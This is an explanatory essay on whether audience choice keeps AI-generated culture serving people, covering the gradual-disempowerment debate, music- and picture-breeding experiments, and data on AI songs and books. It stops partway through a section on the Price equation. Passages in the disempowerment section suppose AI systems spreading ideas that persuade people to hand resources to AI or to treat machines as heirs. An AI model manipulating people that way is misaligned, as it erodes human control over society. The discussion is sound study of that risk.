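# Does human choice among AI-generated options keep culture serving people?

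## What is the claim that human choice keeps culture serving people?

AI systems now produce songs, stories, recipes, political arguments, pictures and video. Some people argue that this poses little threat to human culture as long as people decide which of these things spread. If nobody likes a song, nobody plays it, and it disappears, whether a person or a machine wrote it. On this view, culture would continue to suit people even if machines produced most of it. The argument took its present form in replies to a 2025 paper on how AI could weaken people's hold on society without a sudden takeover. It draws on the study of cultural evolution, where researchers treat cultural change as something like natural selection.

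### How culture changes, and where AI comes in

In *Machine culture*, Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues define culture as information that people acquire from one another and that can affect what they do. This includes table manners, farming methods and religious beliefs as well as songs and novels. In *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026) count values, practices, norms, symbols and tools as culture. Each of these comes in different versions, and a version that competes with others to be adopted by people is a cultural variant.

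In this vocabulary, variation means that different versions exist in a population. Transmission means that they pass from one person to another, by teaching or by watching and copying. Selection happens when people adopt some versions more than others, for example because those versions are more useful, more popular, or a better fit with what people already do. Versions also become common or rare by chance, and one that people copy accurately can outlast one that they liked better but kept copying inaccurately.

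Jan Kulveit, the lead author of the 2025 paper, explains the idea using the many recipes for Black Forest cake in *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, the written version of a talk. Some recipes taste better, some use local ingredients, some are easier to pass on, and since Instagram, those that make a cake that photographs well may have an advantage.

AI can now take part in the variation, transmission and selection of recipes. Suppose a home baker asks a chatbot for a Black Forest cake without dairy. The chatbot may write a recipe that nobody had written before, which adds variation. It also transmits the method, as a grandmother or a cookbook would have done. If the baker looks for a video instead, a recommender (a system that picks and ranks the few items a person sees out of a large catalogue) selects a dozen of the thousands of cake videos, and she selects one of those. Brinkmann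 and colleagues point out that people also select among machines, by rating their outputs during training or by switching from one chatbot to another, and that human and machine producers compete for the same work.

The baker is made up, but people do adopt machine-made variants. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, partly with moves that human players would hardly ever have made. Human play, as measured by a later Go program, had barely improved since 1950, but it improved suddenly after the match. Players had copied some of AlphaGo's strategies and had also begun to find moves unlike those of either the program or earlier human players.

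None of this depends on whether a machine can be an artist. The essay *Even if AI makes art, it may be bad for culture* points out that people can accept that algorithms produce art and still worry about what the commercial spread of such systems does to human culture.

### The worry: culture without human hosts

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that the economy, the state and culture have stayed roughly in line with human interests because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because they could not function without people. Both influences weaken as AI takes over human labour and thinking.

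Culture depended especially heavily on people. Songs and creeds existed only in human minds and in things humans made for each other, and only humans could create new ones. Many cultural variants harmed the people who carried them, but the harm was limited because a variant that ruined its carriers had little chance of spreading.

In his talk, Kulveit points out that no cake recipe is millions of words long or kills the person who follows it. He also describes a case from southern Africa, where in 1856 a young Xhosa woman, Nongqawuse, prophesied that if her people killed their cattle and destroyed their grain, their ancestors would rise and drive out the British. The Xhosa killed about 400,000 cattle, and about 40,000 people starved. As far as Kulveit can tell, nobody holds the belief today, and he thinks it died out because it wrecked the community that held it.

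Kulveit compares this to a trade-off from epidemiology: a germ that kills its hosts too quickly spreads poorly, but this stops protecting a species once the germ lives mainly in another one. If AI systems can write variants, pass them to each other and choose among them, an idea could spread regardless of its effect on people. The early signs he cites are comic. In May 2024 Google's AI suggested putting glue in pizza sauce, a tip from an old Reddit joke. A journalist tried it and wrote about it, and soon AI systems were citing the article. In the longer run, he expects less self-destruction of the Xhosa kind and more variants that persuade people to devote resources to spreading them.

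In *Memetic Capture*, Sahoo (2026) divides the same worry into three parts: machines can displace people as makers of culture, as the ones who sort it, and as the conversation partners with whom people work out what they value. According to Sahoo, when machines take over the sorting, people remain consumers but lose any meaningful say over which ideas and tastes spread.

One reader of Kulveit's talk objected that the reasoning seems to prove too much. The reader noted that there are more than nine million Xhosa today, and that most ideas in the world have never needed Xhosa brains to spread, yet they haven't evolved to be as bad as possible for the Xhosa. Another reader asked why anyone would expect them to. An idea that no longer needs a group of people to spread faces no selection pressure either to spare them or to hurt them. The fairer reading of the worry seems to be that culture no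 longer dependent on people would evolve without regard to their welfare, and how much this harmed them would depend on what else the variants were competing for.

### The reply: people are still the audience

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, who studies the risks of advanced AI, agrees that the need to keep people alive and productive has so far constrained cultural evolution, and that AI could remove this constraint. He also expects AI to make most of the culture that people consume. But he finds no reason in the paper to think that people will stop being the main consumers. If they continue to dominate demand, he argues, they could constrain cultural evolution through that role alone.

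In the past, a group that preached human extinction would have lost out by acting on that ideology. Davidson grants that this check disappears once machines do the work. But he argues that the ideology would still have to attract followers. People have strong instincts against dying, and he expects them to have a great deal of money. He makes a similar argument about culture that AI systems make for one another. If people can understand that it has bad effects on them, they will prefer to deal with AI systems that are better for them. He adds that people tend to copy those who are visibly flourishing.

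Davidson's argument depends on people keeping much more money than AI systems have. He thinks they will, because people will still own capital even if wages vanish, and governments can tax whatever AI systems earn. He concedes that very anti-human cultures could evolve if people lost both their wealth and their legal protections. He also sets aside misaligned AI, meaning roughly AI that pursues aims at odds with those of the people it works for. He calls his notes rough and says the argument is not conclusive.

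Kulveit answered that culture largely sets what consumers want. Another commenter under Davidson's post tried to defend the claim without the condition about wealth. The commenter observed that the court of Louis XVI read Voltaire, although his opinions were bad for aristocrats, because few people were that witty and hardly any of them wrote for the aristocrats' side. AI, the commenter argued, would end the shortage of wit. Groups friendly to humans might pay for only 1% of the AI systems that generate content, while groups friendly to AI pay for the other 99%. If a small share of the resources is enough to make content about as engaging as it can get, both groups will hold an audience equally well, and the message that people like better will win.

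A simpler version of the same claim came up when the paper was posted on LessWrong, a forum where many people who work on AI risk argue in public. One commenter assumed that developers can prevent their AI systems from lying egregiously, that AI systems don't get strong rights before people have good reason to trust them, and that no all-out global war breaks out. Under those assumptions, the commenter expected people to stay able to choose what culture they consume. Raymond Douglas, the paper's second author, replied that he wasn't sure why that would help. The commenter answered that, even with AI-made content and AI friends to suit each person, it was hard to see how everybody would be fooled about the state of the world so thoroughly that the rest of the paper's scenario could follow.

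The two were partly addressing different points, because Douglas did not deny in the answer that people will go on choosing. When readers of the Xhosa talk asked for concrete examples, Kulveit offered cases in which people come to believe that AI systems are their rightful heirs and give them resources, or decide that it is philosophically sound to plug themselves into a pleasure machine permanently. In both cases, people agree to the outcome. The two sides disagree about how much an audience can accomplish by accepting or rejecting what it is offered.

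### The argument as premises

Nobody in these exchanges wrote the argument out in full. Step by step, it runs like this:

1. A cultural variant survives only if people take it up.
2. People take up the variants that serve them.
3. Both of these things hold no matter who or what made the variant.

So the variants that survive will serve people, even if AI systems make nearly all of them.

It used to be almost a truism that variants need people to take them up, since they could survive nowhere else. Davidson's version is a little looser. He allows for culture that passes between machines and relies on human spending to affect it indirectly, so money matters a lot to him and little to the commenter with Voltaire. Taking up a variant also has to mean more than looking at it. Someone who bakes the cake from a video twice and gives the recipe to a neighbour has taken it up, but someone who scrolls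 past the video hasn't.

The claim that human choice keeps culture serving people depends on the premise that people take up what serves them. Without that premise, people's choices would still decide what spreads, but we couldn't conclude that the result was good for them. Guilbeault and colleagues name learnability, salience and appeal among the factors that determine how well ideas survive. An idea could have all three and benefit nobody, so the premise assumes that ideas with these qualities usually benefit people.

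The claim applies to AI because it doesn't depend on who produces the variants. According to the claim, machines could produce different variants from the ones people would have produced, and vastly more of them, and culture would still serve people as long as people kept choosing among them in the same way.

The premises also leave open how much selective power people have, meaning how far their choices change which variants survive, compared with what would have survived anyway. If all the recipes that reached the baker were equally dull, she could choose freely among them and still end up with a dull cake. The argument works only if people's selective power is large enough to matter, which free choice alone doesn't guarantee.

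### What "serving people" could mean

A culture could serve people by giving them what they pick now, what they would endorse on reflection, or what is good for them whether or not they ever agree. These can easily differ. Late at night, the baker clicks on the cake with the most spectacular photograph. The next morning, she would say she had wanted a recipe that works. Her doctor may think neither cake is good for her.

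Researchers have described the same gaps. Brinkmann and colleagues observe that recommenders often aim to maximise engagement because that is how the businesses behind them make money. They suggest studying where engagement differs from users' own preferences, and when more of it makes users better or worse off. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, considers someone who, because of manipulation or some other pressure, acts effectively on values that aren't authentically their own. That person gets what they pick but might not endorse it on reflection.

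Defenders of the argument don't all use the same standard. Davidson writes about well-being and about culture that helps people flourish. The commenter with Voltaire starts from what people find more appealing, then hopes, without certainty, that in an open contest of ideas AI will persuade people to give up power only if giving it up is right. If serving people just means giving them what they pick, the premise that they take up what serves them is true almost by definition, and very little follows from it. If it means doing them good, the premise is a much stronger claim and could easily be false.

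The examples of songs and cakes also make choosing look simpler than it is. Culture in this debate includes beliefs and norms, which people don't pick the way they pick a song. People grow up with norms, such as rules about politeness, and neighbours punish those who break them. Someone who holds a belief thinks it is true, so they don't see it as one of several options that happens to suit them. The Xhosa who killed their cattle, for example, believed a prophecy that promised new and better animals. A disease was already spreading among their herds, which made the promise easier to believe. Kulveit remarks that they would have voted to kill the cattle.

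## Can audience choice produce good work without human authors?

If it makes no difference who produces a cultural variant, people should be able to get good work from a machine with no taste just by choosing among its outputs. Armand Leroi, an evolutionary biologist at Imperial College London, tested this with music. He suspected that listeners had driven much of the change in music usually credited to a line of geniuses such as Bach, Beethoven and Brahms. In Imperial's *On the origin of music by means of natural selection* (2012), he said that people make a choice whenever they download one track and not another, and that "a million choices is a million creative acts".

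### Music bred by ratings

*Evolution of Music by Public Choice* (MacCallum, Mauch and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment in which Leroi's team let the public breed music. Their program, DarwinTunes, kept a population of 100 eight-second loops of sound. Every loop had a digital genome, code that determined which notes played and when. To make a new loop, the program combined random pieces of code from two parents and added random mutations.

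New Atlas' *Winners in sonic experiment prosper and evolve, losers become extinct* describes how the team began with two random founders, nicknamed Adam and Eve, and let their descendants breed for 100 generations with nobody listening. They used plain computer tones because people already have associations with the sound of a piano or a guitar.

Visitors to a website then heard the loops in random order and rated each one on a five-point scale from "I can't stand it" to "I love it", without seeing anyone else's ratings. Once 20 loops had been rated, the ten with the highest ratings were matched into five pairs, and each pair produced four offspring. These 20 new loops replaced all 20 old ones, including the parents, as the next generation.

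By the time the paper came out, 2,513 generations had produced 50,480 loops, and 6,931 people had given 85,533 ratings. That is fewer than two ratings per loop, so the survival of many loops must have depended on one person's rating.

Ratings collected during the experiment couldn't show whether the music was improving, since listeners might have become pickier as the loops got better. So the team drew 2,000 loops at random from all generations and asked people to rate them without telling them which generation each loop came from. Appeal had risen quickly for the first 500 to 600 generations and then levelled off. Software measurements of chord clarity and rhythmic complexity followed the same pattern.

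As a control, the team also bred loops with no human ratings. By generation 100, the loops that listeners had selected had much clearer chords and more complex rhythms than the controls. This comparison directly measures the effect of listeners' choices, because the controls show what would have survived without them.

In Scientific American's *How Listeners Shape the Evolution of Music*, Leroi said the music resembled electronic dance music, and that you could dance to it but wouldn't want to listen to it all night. He suspected the website had attracted a lot of ravers, who bred what they already liked. A New Atlas reader who tried the site called the result OK electronica.

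The starting material may also have been more musical than the press suggested. A *Science* headline described a program that evolves music from noise. New Music USA's *DarwinTunes and Cultural Reductionism* objected that the loops shared a metre, a tempo and, for the most part, a pitch centre, so listeners were mainly changing texture and timbre. If so, the programmers had done part of the composing before anyone rated a loop.

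Calling the later loops better raises a deeper difficulty. In *From Beethoven to Beyoncé*, Sinclair, Ursell and colleagues (2022) ask whether art can improve over time as tools do. On the most common philosophical view, a work has aesthetic value because of the experiences it gives people. These experiences differ, so the same death metal track can delight one listener and torture another. A rise in average ratings therefore shows that the loops came to suit the website's visitors. That is enough for the argument only if serving people means nothing more than giving them what they pick.

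### Why the improvement stopped

People kept rating loops for about 1,900 generations after the loops' appeal had levelled off. The music still had room to improve, because it hadn't reached the combination of chord clarity and rhythmic complexity that the researchers estimated would please listeners most.

To find the cause, they used the Price equation, which divides the change in a population's average into a part due to which parents had offspring and a part due to how the offspring differed from their parents. The problem was mostly in the second part, because the offspring of popular loops had become too unlike their parents to inherit what had made the parents popular.

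MacCallum told New Atlas that as the tunes became more complex, random mixing broke up melodies, basslines and rhythms that had worked well together. A loop might inherit two basslines and no tune. The BEACON Center, a research group that works on digital evolution, summarised a commentary in which its member Chris Adami similarly argued that good chords and good rhythms had come to occur together, and that mixing was probably separating them. Another possibility is that pleasing music is so fragile that almost any mutation makes it worse. The team later changed the program to mix like with like.

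So for most of the experiment, listeners' choices seem to have made up for the damage that the program did in each generation. Without those choices the music would presumably have got worse, but they couldn't make it any better while the program kept scrambling the listeners' favourites.

Later work on another musical system shows how much the method of copying can matter. Shiju, Arras and colleagues (2025), in *A digital DNA system favours the superiority of unidirectional inheritance*, stored the melody of Beethoven's "Ode to Joy" as a DNA sequence. If each new generation copies only the sequence, a wrong note in a performance isn't passed on. Changes to the tune occurred twice as often when each new sequence was written from the music as it sounded, which passes on wrong notes. A musician who learns a song by ear also copies from the sound, but a good musician can correct a wrong note,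 which neither DarwinTunes nor the DNA system could do.

### Breeding pictures without a goal

DarwinTunes pooled the opinions of thousands of people, while Picbreeder, a website that Kenneth Stanley's research group at the University of Central Florida launched in 2007, let each visitor breed pictures alone. The visitor saw a grid of pictures, clicked on the ones she liked, and got a new grid of their mutated offspring. A small neural network drew each picture by computing the shade of each point from its position. Mutations changed the network's connections or added new parts. The visitor could publish a picture she liked, and anyone else could continue breeding from it.

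People began with vague blobs and ended up with recognisable faces, skulls, butterflies and cars that nobody had drawn. Stanley bred one of the cars himself, starting from another user's picture of an alien face. After a few generations, the eyes had moved down and begun to look like wheels.

Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tried to get a computer to recreate some of these pictures. At each step, the computer kept whatever looked most like the finished picture. It generally failed on the more complex pictures, even with many more generations than the users had needed.

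In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), Stanley and his colleague Joel Lehman concluded that the steps leading to a good picture usually don't resemble it, so a search that keeps only what resembles the goal will discard them. A search for a car would have discarded the alien face that led to one. Picbreeder's users found the car because they kept whatever interested them.

This is good evidence that people choosing among blind mutations can arrive at things nobody designed. But Picbreeder's users behaved more like hobbyists than a mass audience. Each made a series of choices, followed a private whim, and left the results where others could build on them. An alien face needed only one admirer to survive, whereas in DarwinTunes a loop that one listener loved and the next couldn't stand might well have died out. If Stanley and Lehman are right, a market that keeps only what most people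 like today could lose many of the odd things that would later have led to good work.

### Picking the best of a machine's poems

The programs behind DarwinTunes and Picbreeder started with no information about what people like. Modern generators (AI systems that produce text, images, music or video) are trained on an enormous amount of human work, so the first options people choose from are much better.

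Köbis and Mossink (2021), in *Artificial intelligence versus Maya Angelou*, tested how human selection affects people's ability to recognise machine-written poems. They gave GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, the first lines of human poems to continue. They then paired each human poem with a machine poem that was either chosen at random or picked by a person as the best of GPT-2's attempts. Across two experiments, 830 people took part, and those asked to identify the human poem earned money for correct answers. They could recognise the randomly chosen machine poems, but not reliably the ones a person had picked.

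Selection therefore made GPT-2's poems more convincing as human work, but readers slightly preferred the human poems, whether or not they knew that a machine had written the others. Selection also happened only once, before the readers saw any poems. The person who picked the best poem acted as an editor, and the design doesn't show that the readers would have picked the same one.

GPT-2 often became incoherent after a few lines, so the person choosing had plenty to reject. In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, Porter and Machery (2024) ran a similar test with ChatGPT 3.5 but deliberately used the first poems it produced, without selecting among them. Readers who weren't poetry experts identified the author correctly 46.6% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected by chance.

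ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date. A capable generator's poems can pass as human without anyone choosing among them, so we can no longer learn much about selection from this kind of test. People's choices can still determine which of many competent poems get read, but whether readers benefit depends on how much the poems differ.

### Do audiences or makers drive change?

Claidière, Kirby and Sperber (2012), who think that culture changes mainly while people are passing it on, soon objected to DarwinTunes in *Effect of psychological bias separates cultural from biological evolution*. They agreed that listeners' preferences matter and had often been overlooked, but argued that the design exaggerated their role. The program's mutations were random, so only the ratings could push the music in any particular direction. In real culture, people constantly make changes that are far from random to what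 they pass on.

Someone who retells a story tends to drop the parts that are hard to remember and tidy up the rest. Over many retellings, the story drifts towards a form that comes easily to human minds, even if nobody chose between two versions. Researchers call this cultural attraction. Claidière and colleagues cite experiments by Kirby and others in which people learned an artificial language, and the next people learned from what they produced. Nobody selected anything, but the languages acquired basic properties of real ones.

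Makers also change their work deliberately. In The World's *Musical Evolution Shaped by Consumers* (2013), the neuroscientist Daniel Levitin praised DarwinTunes as a compelling illustration of the consumer's role. But he said it didn't represent the real world, where musicians also shape what their audience finds pleasing. In *Cultural Selection* (2024), Lewens argues more generally that selection isn't necessary to explain how cultural practices become refined, and uses a case study to show how much human agency contributes.

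The simplest answer from those who favour selection is that makers select too. MacCallum and colleagues begin their paper by saying that composers, performers and consumers all favour some musical variants over others. A songwriter who tries ten endings selects one, and her audience never hears the other nine. MacCallum and colleagues also accept that human music evolves in a more complicated way than their loops did. They close by saying that the relative importance of selection by producers, by consumers and by groups is unknown, a passage quoted in Discover's *The return of the repressed*.

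The two schools may also have different domains in mind. Sinclair and colleagues suggest that the usual selection account, in which people choose variants and copy them faithfully, fits technology best. A canoe has to float whatever people think of it, but a song's success depends only on its listeners, so they expect psychological pulls like attraction to matter more in the arts. If they are right, audience choice probably explains less of the real history of music, which Leroi's team studied, than of the history of canoes.

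The controls still show that ratings changed the music, and Claidière and colleagues don't deny that selection has a role. A defender of the argument about AI could say that it doesn't matter how music evolved in the past, as long as audiences can steer it in future.

But the objection is stronger than that reply allows. If human makers and retellers have always shaped culture to suit human minds, then audience choice was never the only thing keeping it suited to people. When a machine writes the song, it selects which ending to keep, and people may never hear the nine it rejects. When a chatbot retells a story, any changes come from the chatbot's own tendencies. It learned many of these from people, so the changes may often be harmless. Still, Claidière and colleagues point out that changes influence the outcome more, relative to selection, when they are more frequent and directed, and a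 generator makes many changes that are far from random.

### What the experiments gave their audiences

Unlike most audiences, DarwinTunes listeners chose among variants produced by mutations that did not favour sad songs, cheap songs or songs about a product. With biased variation, where some kinds of variants are more likely to be produced before anyone chooses among them, the listeners would have had to counteract the bias through their ratings. The programmers set limits, such as a shared tempo, but within those limits the ratings guided how the loops evolved. Picbreeder's networks also had a bias, towards smooth and symmetrical shapes, but nobody had built them to make people like one subject more than another.

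The listeners also got a fair sample. The program played the loops in random order, so a new loop didn't need fame, a marketing budget or a good place in a ranking to be heard. A song on a streaming service, by contrast, may never reach the people who would have liked it. Listeners didn't know what others had thought of a loop, which matters because people's choices can change when they see what is popular. But DarwinTunes listeners couldn't reject all 20 loops, because the ten they disliked least bred even if they hated every one.

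The researchers weren't selling anything. Their program bred from the highest-rated loops because they wanted to know what people liked, and they had no reason to prefer a loop that kept someone on the website longer. A company that sells subscriptions or advertising may have such a reason. It could run the same breeding scheme with listening time in place of ratings. Its listeners would still be choosing at every step, but they would be breeding music that is hard to switch off, which might not be the music they would have given five points.

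## What do audiences pick when AI-made and human-made work compete?

DarwinTunes listeners could choose only among machine-made loops. People using streaming services and online bookshops can also choose human work, and several companies and economists have counted how much of each they choose. People who pick AI songs because they like them may be well served, so the argument about human choice doesn't require AI-made work to lose. But if AI systems supply a lot of work and people choose very little of it, audiences may be able to keep out what they don't want.

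### Music: half of the uploads, little of the listening

Deezer, a French streaming service, has checked new tracks for signs of AI since January 2025. According to The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026), fully AI-generated tracks made up roughly 10% of daily uploads at first and 18% by April 2025. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reports about 90,000 such tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days in June 2026. These tracks received only 1% to 3% of streams.

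Many of those streams didn't come from people. Deezer judged up to 85% of them fraudulent in 2025, compared with 8% across its whole catalogue. Services pay royalties according to plays, so a fraudster can upload songs and have bots play them. The law firm Venable (2026) describes a North Carolina musician who pleaded guilty to doing this with hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs. His bots played them billions of times and earned him more than $8 million. If 85% is still about right, genuine listening to AI tracks makes up about 0.15% to 0.45% of Deezer's streams.

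Similarly, Apple Music vice-president Oliver Schusser said in April 2026 that more than a third of the tracks the service received were entirely AI-made but that they accounted for less than 0.5% of usage, according to AppleInsider's *AI songs are flooding Apple Music*.

Both companies did the counting themselves, with their own software. Deezer's looks for faint traces that generators leave in the sound, which people usually can't hear. The company says the software misses about two AI tracks in 1,000 and wrongly flags fewer than one human track in 10,000. Deezer can count misses only among tracks whose origin it knows, so the first figure presumably describes generators it has samples from, such as Suno and Udio. The counts also leave out songs that a person made with some help from AI. In an interview reported in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Deezer to Launch AI Music Filter* (2026), Deezer's chief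 executive, Alexis Lanternier, said these songs are harder to detect.

Comparing AI music's share of uploads with its share of streams also makes it look less popular than it may be. Uploads are new, but people stream songs from every decade. New songs by unknown human artists also start with no listeners and compete with all that older music, so they would be a fairer comparison for new AI tracks.

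Listeners also had little chance to come across most of the AI tracks, because Deezer removes every track it detects from its recommendations and editorial playlists. Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, reports a total of more than 42 million such tracks between January 2025 and August 2026. Deezer attributes the low share of listening to this policy, not to listeners' taste. It may be right, but it sells its detection software and so has a reason to say that detection works. It also has no earlier figure for comparison, because it began removing tracks at about the time it began counting them.

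Spotify has removed more than 50 million "slop and spam" tracks from its recommendations in 2026, according to Houghton (2026) in *Spotify Excludes 50M AI Slop Tracks from Recommendations*. It identifies them partly by how often listeners skip or report them, so the removals partly reflect listeners' own choices. Spotify also excludes "AI Personas", artist profiles that don't represent a real person, from a listener's recommendations unless the listener follows them.

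### AI songs that found listeners

Some AI-made songs have found an audience anyway. In 2025, streams of a fake band called the Velvet Sundown rose sharply, and its creators gave out AI-generated photographs of the imaginary musicians, according to Fortune's *Spotify asks creators to label songs when they're AI generated* (2026). That November, "Walk My Walk", by an AI act called Breaking Rust, reached number one on Billboard's Country Digital Song Sales chart. The chart counts paid downloads, which few people still buy, and about 3,000 sales were enough to top it. Those buyers chose the song, but so few sales can't show whether country listeners in general liked it.

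Charts may soon become even less useful for judging whether people like AI songs, because more charts may exclude those songs. Deezer already keeps fully AI-made tracks out of its own charts. In a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries that the polling firm Ipsos conducted for Deezer, 60% of streaming users said the major charts shouldn't include such tracks (Wendel, 2026, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*).

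Playlists are better evidence. More than 53,000 people joined Deezer in October 2026, and nearly 57% of them already had at least one fully AI-made track in their playlists. In the Ipsos survey, 74% of streaming users thought they had none. The two groups are different people, and one track in a library of hundreds is very little listening. Some of the tracks may also have come from playlists other people made. Still, many people seem to have picked an AI song without realising it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that listeners hear the difference and reject AI music.

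### Books, where buyers don't know

Amazon requires people who self-publish books on its platform to disclose AI-generated text to the company, but it doesn't tell buyers. Bookselling therefore comes closer than streaming to a blind test, although buyers still see covers, descriptions and other readers' ratings.

In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (2026), the economists Reimers and Waldfogel studied a sample of more than 330,000 e-books released on Amazon between 2020 and 2025. Monthly e-book releases had roughly tripled since 2022, to more than 300,000. They ran the AI detector Pangram on over 50,000 randomly chosen titles. It found almost no AI text in books from before 2023, but it found some in 30% of books released in 2023 and 45% of those released in 2024. The share passed 60% during 2025.

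Reimers and Waldfogel estimated each book's readership by counting its reader ratings. Books with AI text had far fewer ratings than other books, and their ratings were lower. But the difference in readership narrowed substantially between 2023 and 2025.

Most of that difference seems to have come from who was using AI. Inexperienced writers, and writers whose earlier books had few readers, were more likely to use it. When the economists compared books by the same author, just over a third of the difference remained.

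Reimers and Waldfogel also estimated how much AI books benefited readers. In the simplest version of their model, a reader's benefit from a set of books is proportional to ln(1 + Σe^δ), where δ is each book's average appeal and the sum covers all the books on offer. Adding AI books to the new human-written ones raised this benefit by less than 1% in 2023 and by about 7% in 2025. A later version of the paper, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, describes the gain only as modest.

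In this formula, every extra book adds something to the sum, however bad it is, so AI books were certain to count as a benefit and only the size of that benefit was in doubt. The formula leaves out the time readers waste looking through dull books for a good one. Reimers and Waldfogel also define quality as whatever gets people to buy a book, so their result concerns how well the market gives people what they pick.

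The extra books probably didn't include many more favourites. NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), a summary of an earlier version of the study, describes the best books released in each category and month. The 200th-best book improved because so many more books came out, but the top 100 showed no statistically significant improvement.

### AI-written novels that sold

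In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked at sales instead of ratings. They obtained the full text of 14,419 self-published novels in popular genres such as romance and crime, released on Amazon from January 2023 to March 2026, and matched them with daily sales records. They also used Pangram, and classed a book as substantially AI-written if Pangram flagged more than a quarter of its passages.

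Substantially AI-written books made up 20% of the titles but 12.1% of sales in the three months after release. They made up 10% of the best-selling 5% of books. The researchers followed every book for the same period after release, so their figures compare new books with other new books, unlike the music figures.

The share of sales going to these books rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% by mid-2026. Their share of new releases was also rising, and the 20% of titles is an average over the whole period, so this doesn't mean that they had caught up with human-written books. Chakrabarty and colleagues also left out books that had hardly sold, so many of the AI-written books that buyers ignored are missing. This may be one reason their share of AI titles is so much lower than Reimers and Waldfogel's.

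A few AI-written books did very well. The most successful sold 80,431 copies and took in $643,000. Chakrabarty and colleagues also mention *Shy Girl*, a horror novel that the publisher Hachette cancelled in 2026 after an independent analysis found that AI had written most of it.

The researchers searched the bestsellers for rare phrases that appear in only a handful of earlier books, such as "puff out my cheeks like a demented chipmunk", which was in one AI-written book. Such phrases covered 41.6% of the text in AI-written bestsellers, 37.2% in self-published bestsellers with no AI text, and 19.1% in novels that had won or been nominated for major literary prizes. Among the AI-written bestsellers, those with more of these phrases earned more. This fits the idea that readers of genre fiction like what they already know, though it doesn't prove that any of the bestsellers copied a particular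 book.

Both studies depend on Pangram, so they would share its mistakes. Holloway reports in *Economist Graph Shows AI-Generated Books Now Match Human Output* that writers have argued about claims based on it. In Pangram's own tests, it wrongly flagged 0.04% of human texts and missed 0.14% of AI texts. A long human novel might still have a passage or two wrongly flagged, but hardly a quarter of them. But the software can't detect a plot that a chatbot suggested and a person wrote up in her own words.

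Competition from AI-written books may be reducing human authors' earnings. Chakrabarty and colleagues compared books released in 2023 with those released in 2025 and found that earnings per book had fallen in seven of eight genre groups, even for books with no AI text. The exception was fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror, where AI arrived latest and earnings from books with no AI text rose by 35%. The comparison can't prove that AI caused the falls, since genres differ in many other ways. Reimers and Waldfogel found that established authors were publishing more and that their output without AI had stayed stable. Both findings could be true, because authors can keep writing for some time while each book earns them less.

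Human production did fall in a market for images. Samuel Goldberg and Lam (2025) found that generative AI crowded out images made without it, although the quality and variety of the images on sale increased. Buyers may have gained so far, but they can choose human work only if people still find it worth making.

### What people prefer when they don't know the maker

In a November 2025 Ipsos survey for Deezer, people heard two AI-made songs and one human-made song, and 97% couldn't tell which was which. If they had to classify each song separately, about one in eight would have got all three right by guessing at random, but only 3% did. Perhaps many assumed that all three songs were human-made. Three songs are too few to represent all music, and people who can't tell AI-made songs from human-made ones may still prefer one song to another.

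In the second experiment of their 2024 poetry study, Porter and Machery had readers rate poems by poets such as Shakespeare and Emily Dickinson alongside ChatGPT's imitations of those poets. Readers who were told nothing about who wrote the poems tended to rate the imitations higher. Readers who were told that AI wrote the poems gave lower ratings than those told that a person did, regardless of who actually wrote them. Porter and Machery suggested that the imitations were easier to understand, and that non-expert readers mistook the difficulty of the human poems for incoherence produced by AI.

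The ChatGPT result reversed Köbis and Mossink's earlier finding that readers slightly preferred human poems to GPT-2's. Generators improved a great deal between the two studies, but the studies also used different human poems. The later result also doesn't prove that ChatGPT's poems were better. Readers might prefer an easy poem on a first reading but get more from a Dickinson poem after a week with it, and neither experiment tested this.

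The effect of the label suggests that people object partly to where a work comes from, not only to how it reads or sounds. Surveys support this. In the 2026 Ipsos survey, 54% of people considered it unacceptable for their favourite artist to make a full track with little human involvement, and 72% of streaming users wanted to know when a service was recommending fully AI-made music. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) reports that research by the data company Luminate found listeners like AI music less and less.

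Wanting a human maker is a real preference, even if the listener can't hear the difference. A fan may care that a break-up song came from an actual break-up. But people can act on that preference only if they know who made the song, and most can't tell by listening. Barmack reports in *Apple Music's Big AI Test* that Apple has decided to put a "Made With AI" label on tracks. The decision came months after Schusser reported that AI music made up less than 0.5% of usage, so the label can't explain why usage was so low.

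### Why AI-made work gets so little attention

AI songs' low share of music listening is weak evidence that audiences are rejecting them. Fraudsters uploaded many of the tracks for bots to play, services hid millions of others, and people already had decades of familiar music. Dislike may well have contributed, but we can't tell from the figures how much. If Deezer describes its own policy accurately, the company did much of the selecting before its listeners could choose.

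The book figures are stronger evidence of selection by the audience. Buyers didn't know which books contained AI text, but they still bought fewer copies of those with a lot of it. This suggests that readers can avoid some weak work without a label. But the difference in readership has narrowed as generators have improved and better writers have started to use them, so part of it probably reflected the limits of early AI writing. If the difference disappears, it might be because readers have less reason to avoid AI-written books, not because they have lost any power to choose.

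To separate these explanations, a streaming service could recommend new AI tracks and new human tracks by unknown artists equally often, and tell a random half of its listeners which tracks were AI-made. If listeners without labels skipped the AI tracks more, they would be responding to the music itself. If only listeners with labels did, they would be responding to the fact that AI made it. If neither group did, then demotion, fraud and a preference for familiar music would probably explain most of the low share. Repeating the test with newer music generators would show whether any dislike of the sound was temporary.

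## If AI output leans one way, can human selection still set the direction?

Unlike the random mutations in DarwinTunes, a generator's output may lean towards one kind of work. A chatbot that writes a hundred stories might give ninety of them happy endings, and it might soften the ending of a sad story when asked to shorten it. Readers might still prefer sad endings and pass those stories on more often. Which endings survive would then depend on how strong the readers' preference is compared with the chatbot's lean. Researchers who study genes and culture have already worked out much of the math.

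### Separating selection from alteration

Leroi's team used the Price equation to find out why their music had stopped improving. George Price, a former chemist and science journalist, published it in 1970. In symbols:

w̄Δz̄ = cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

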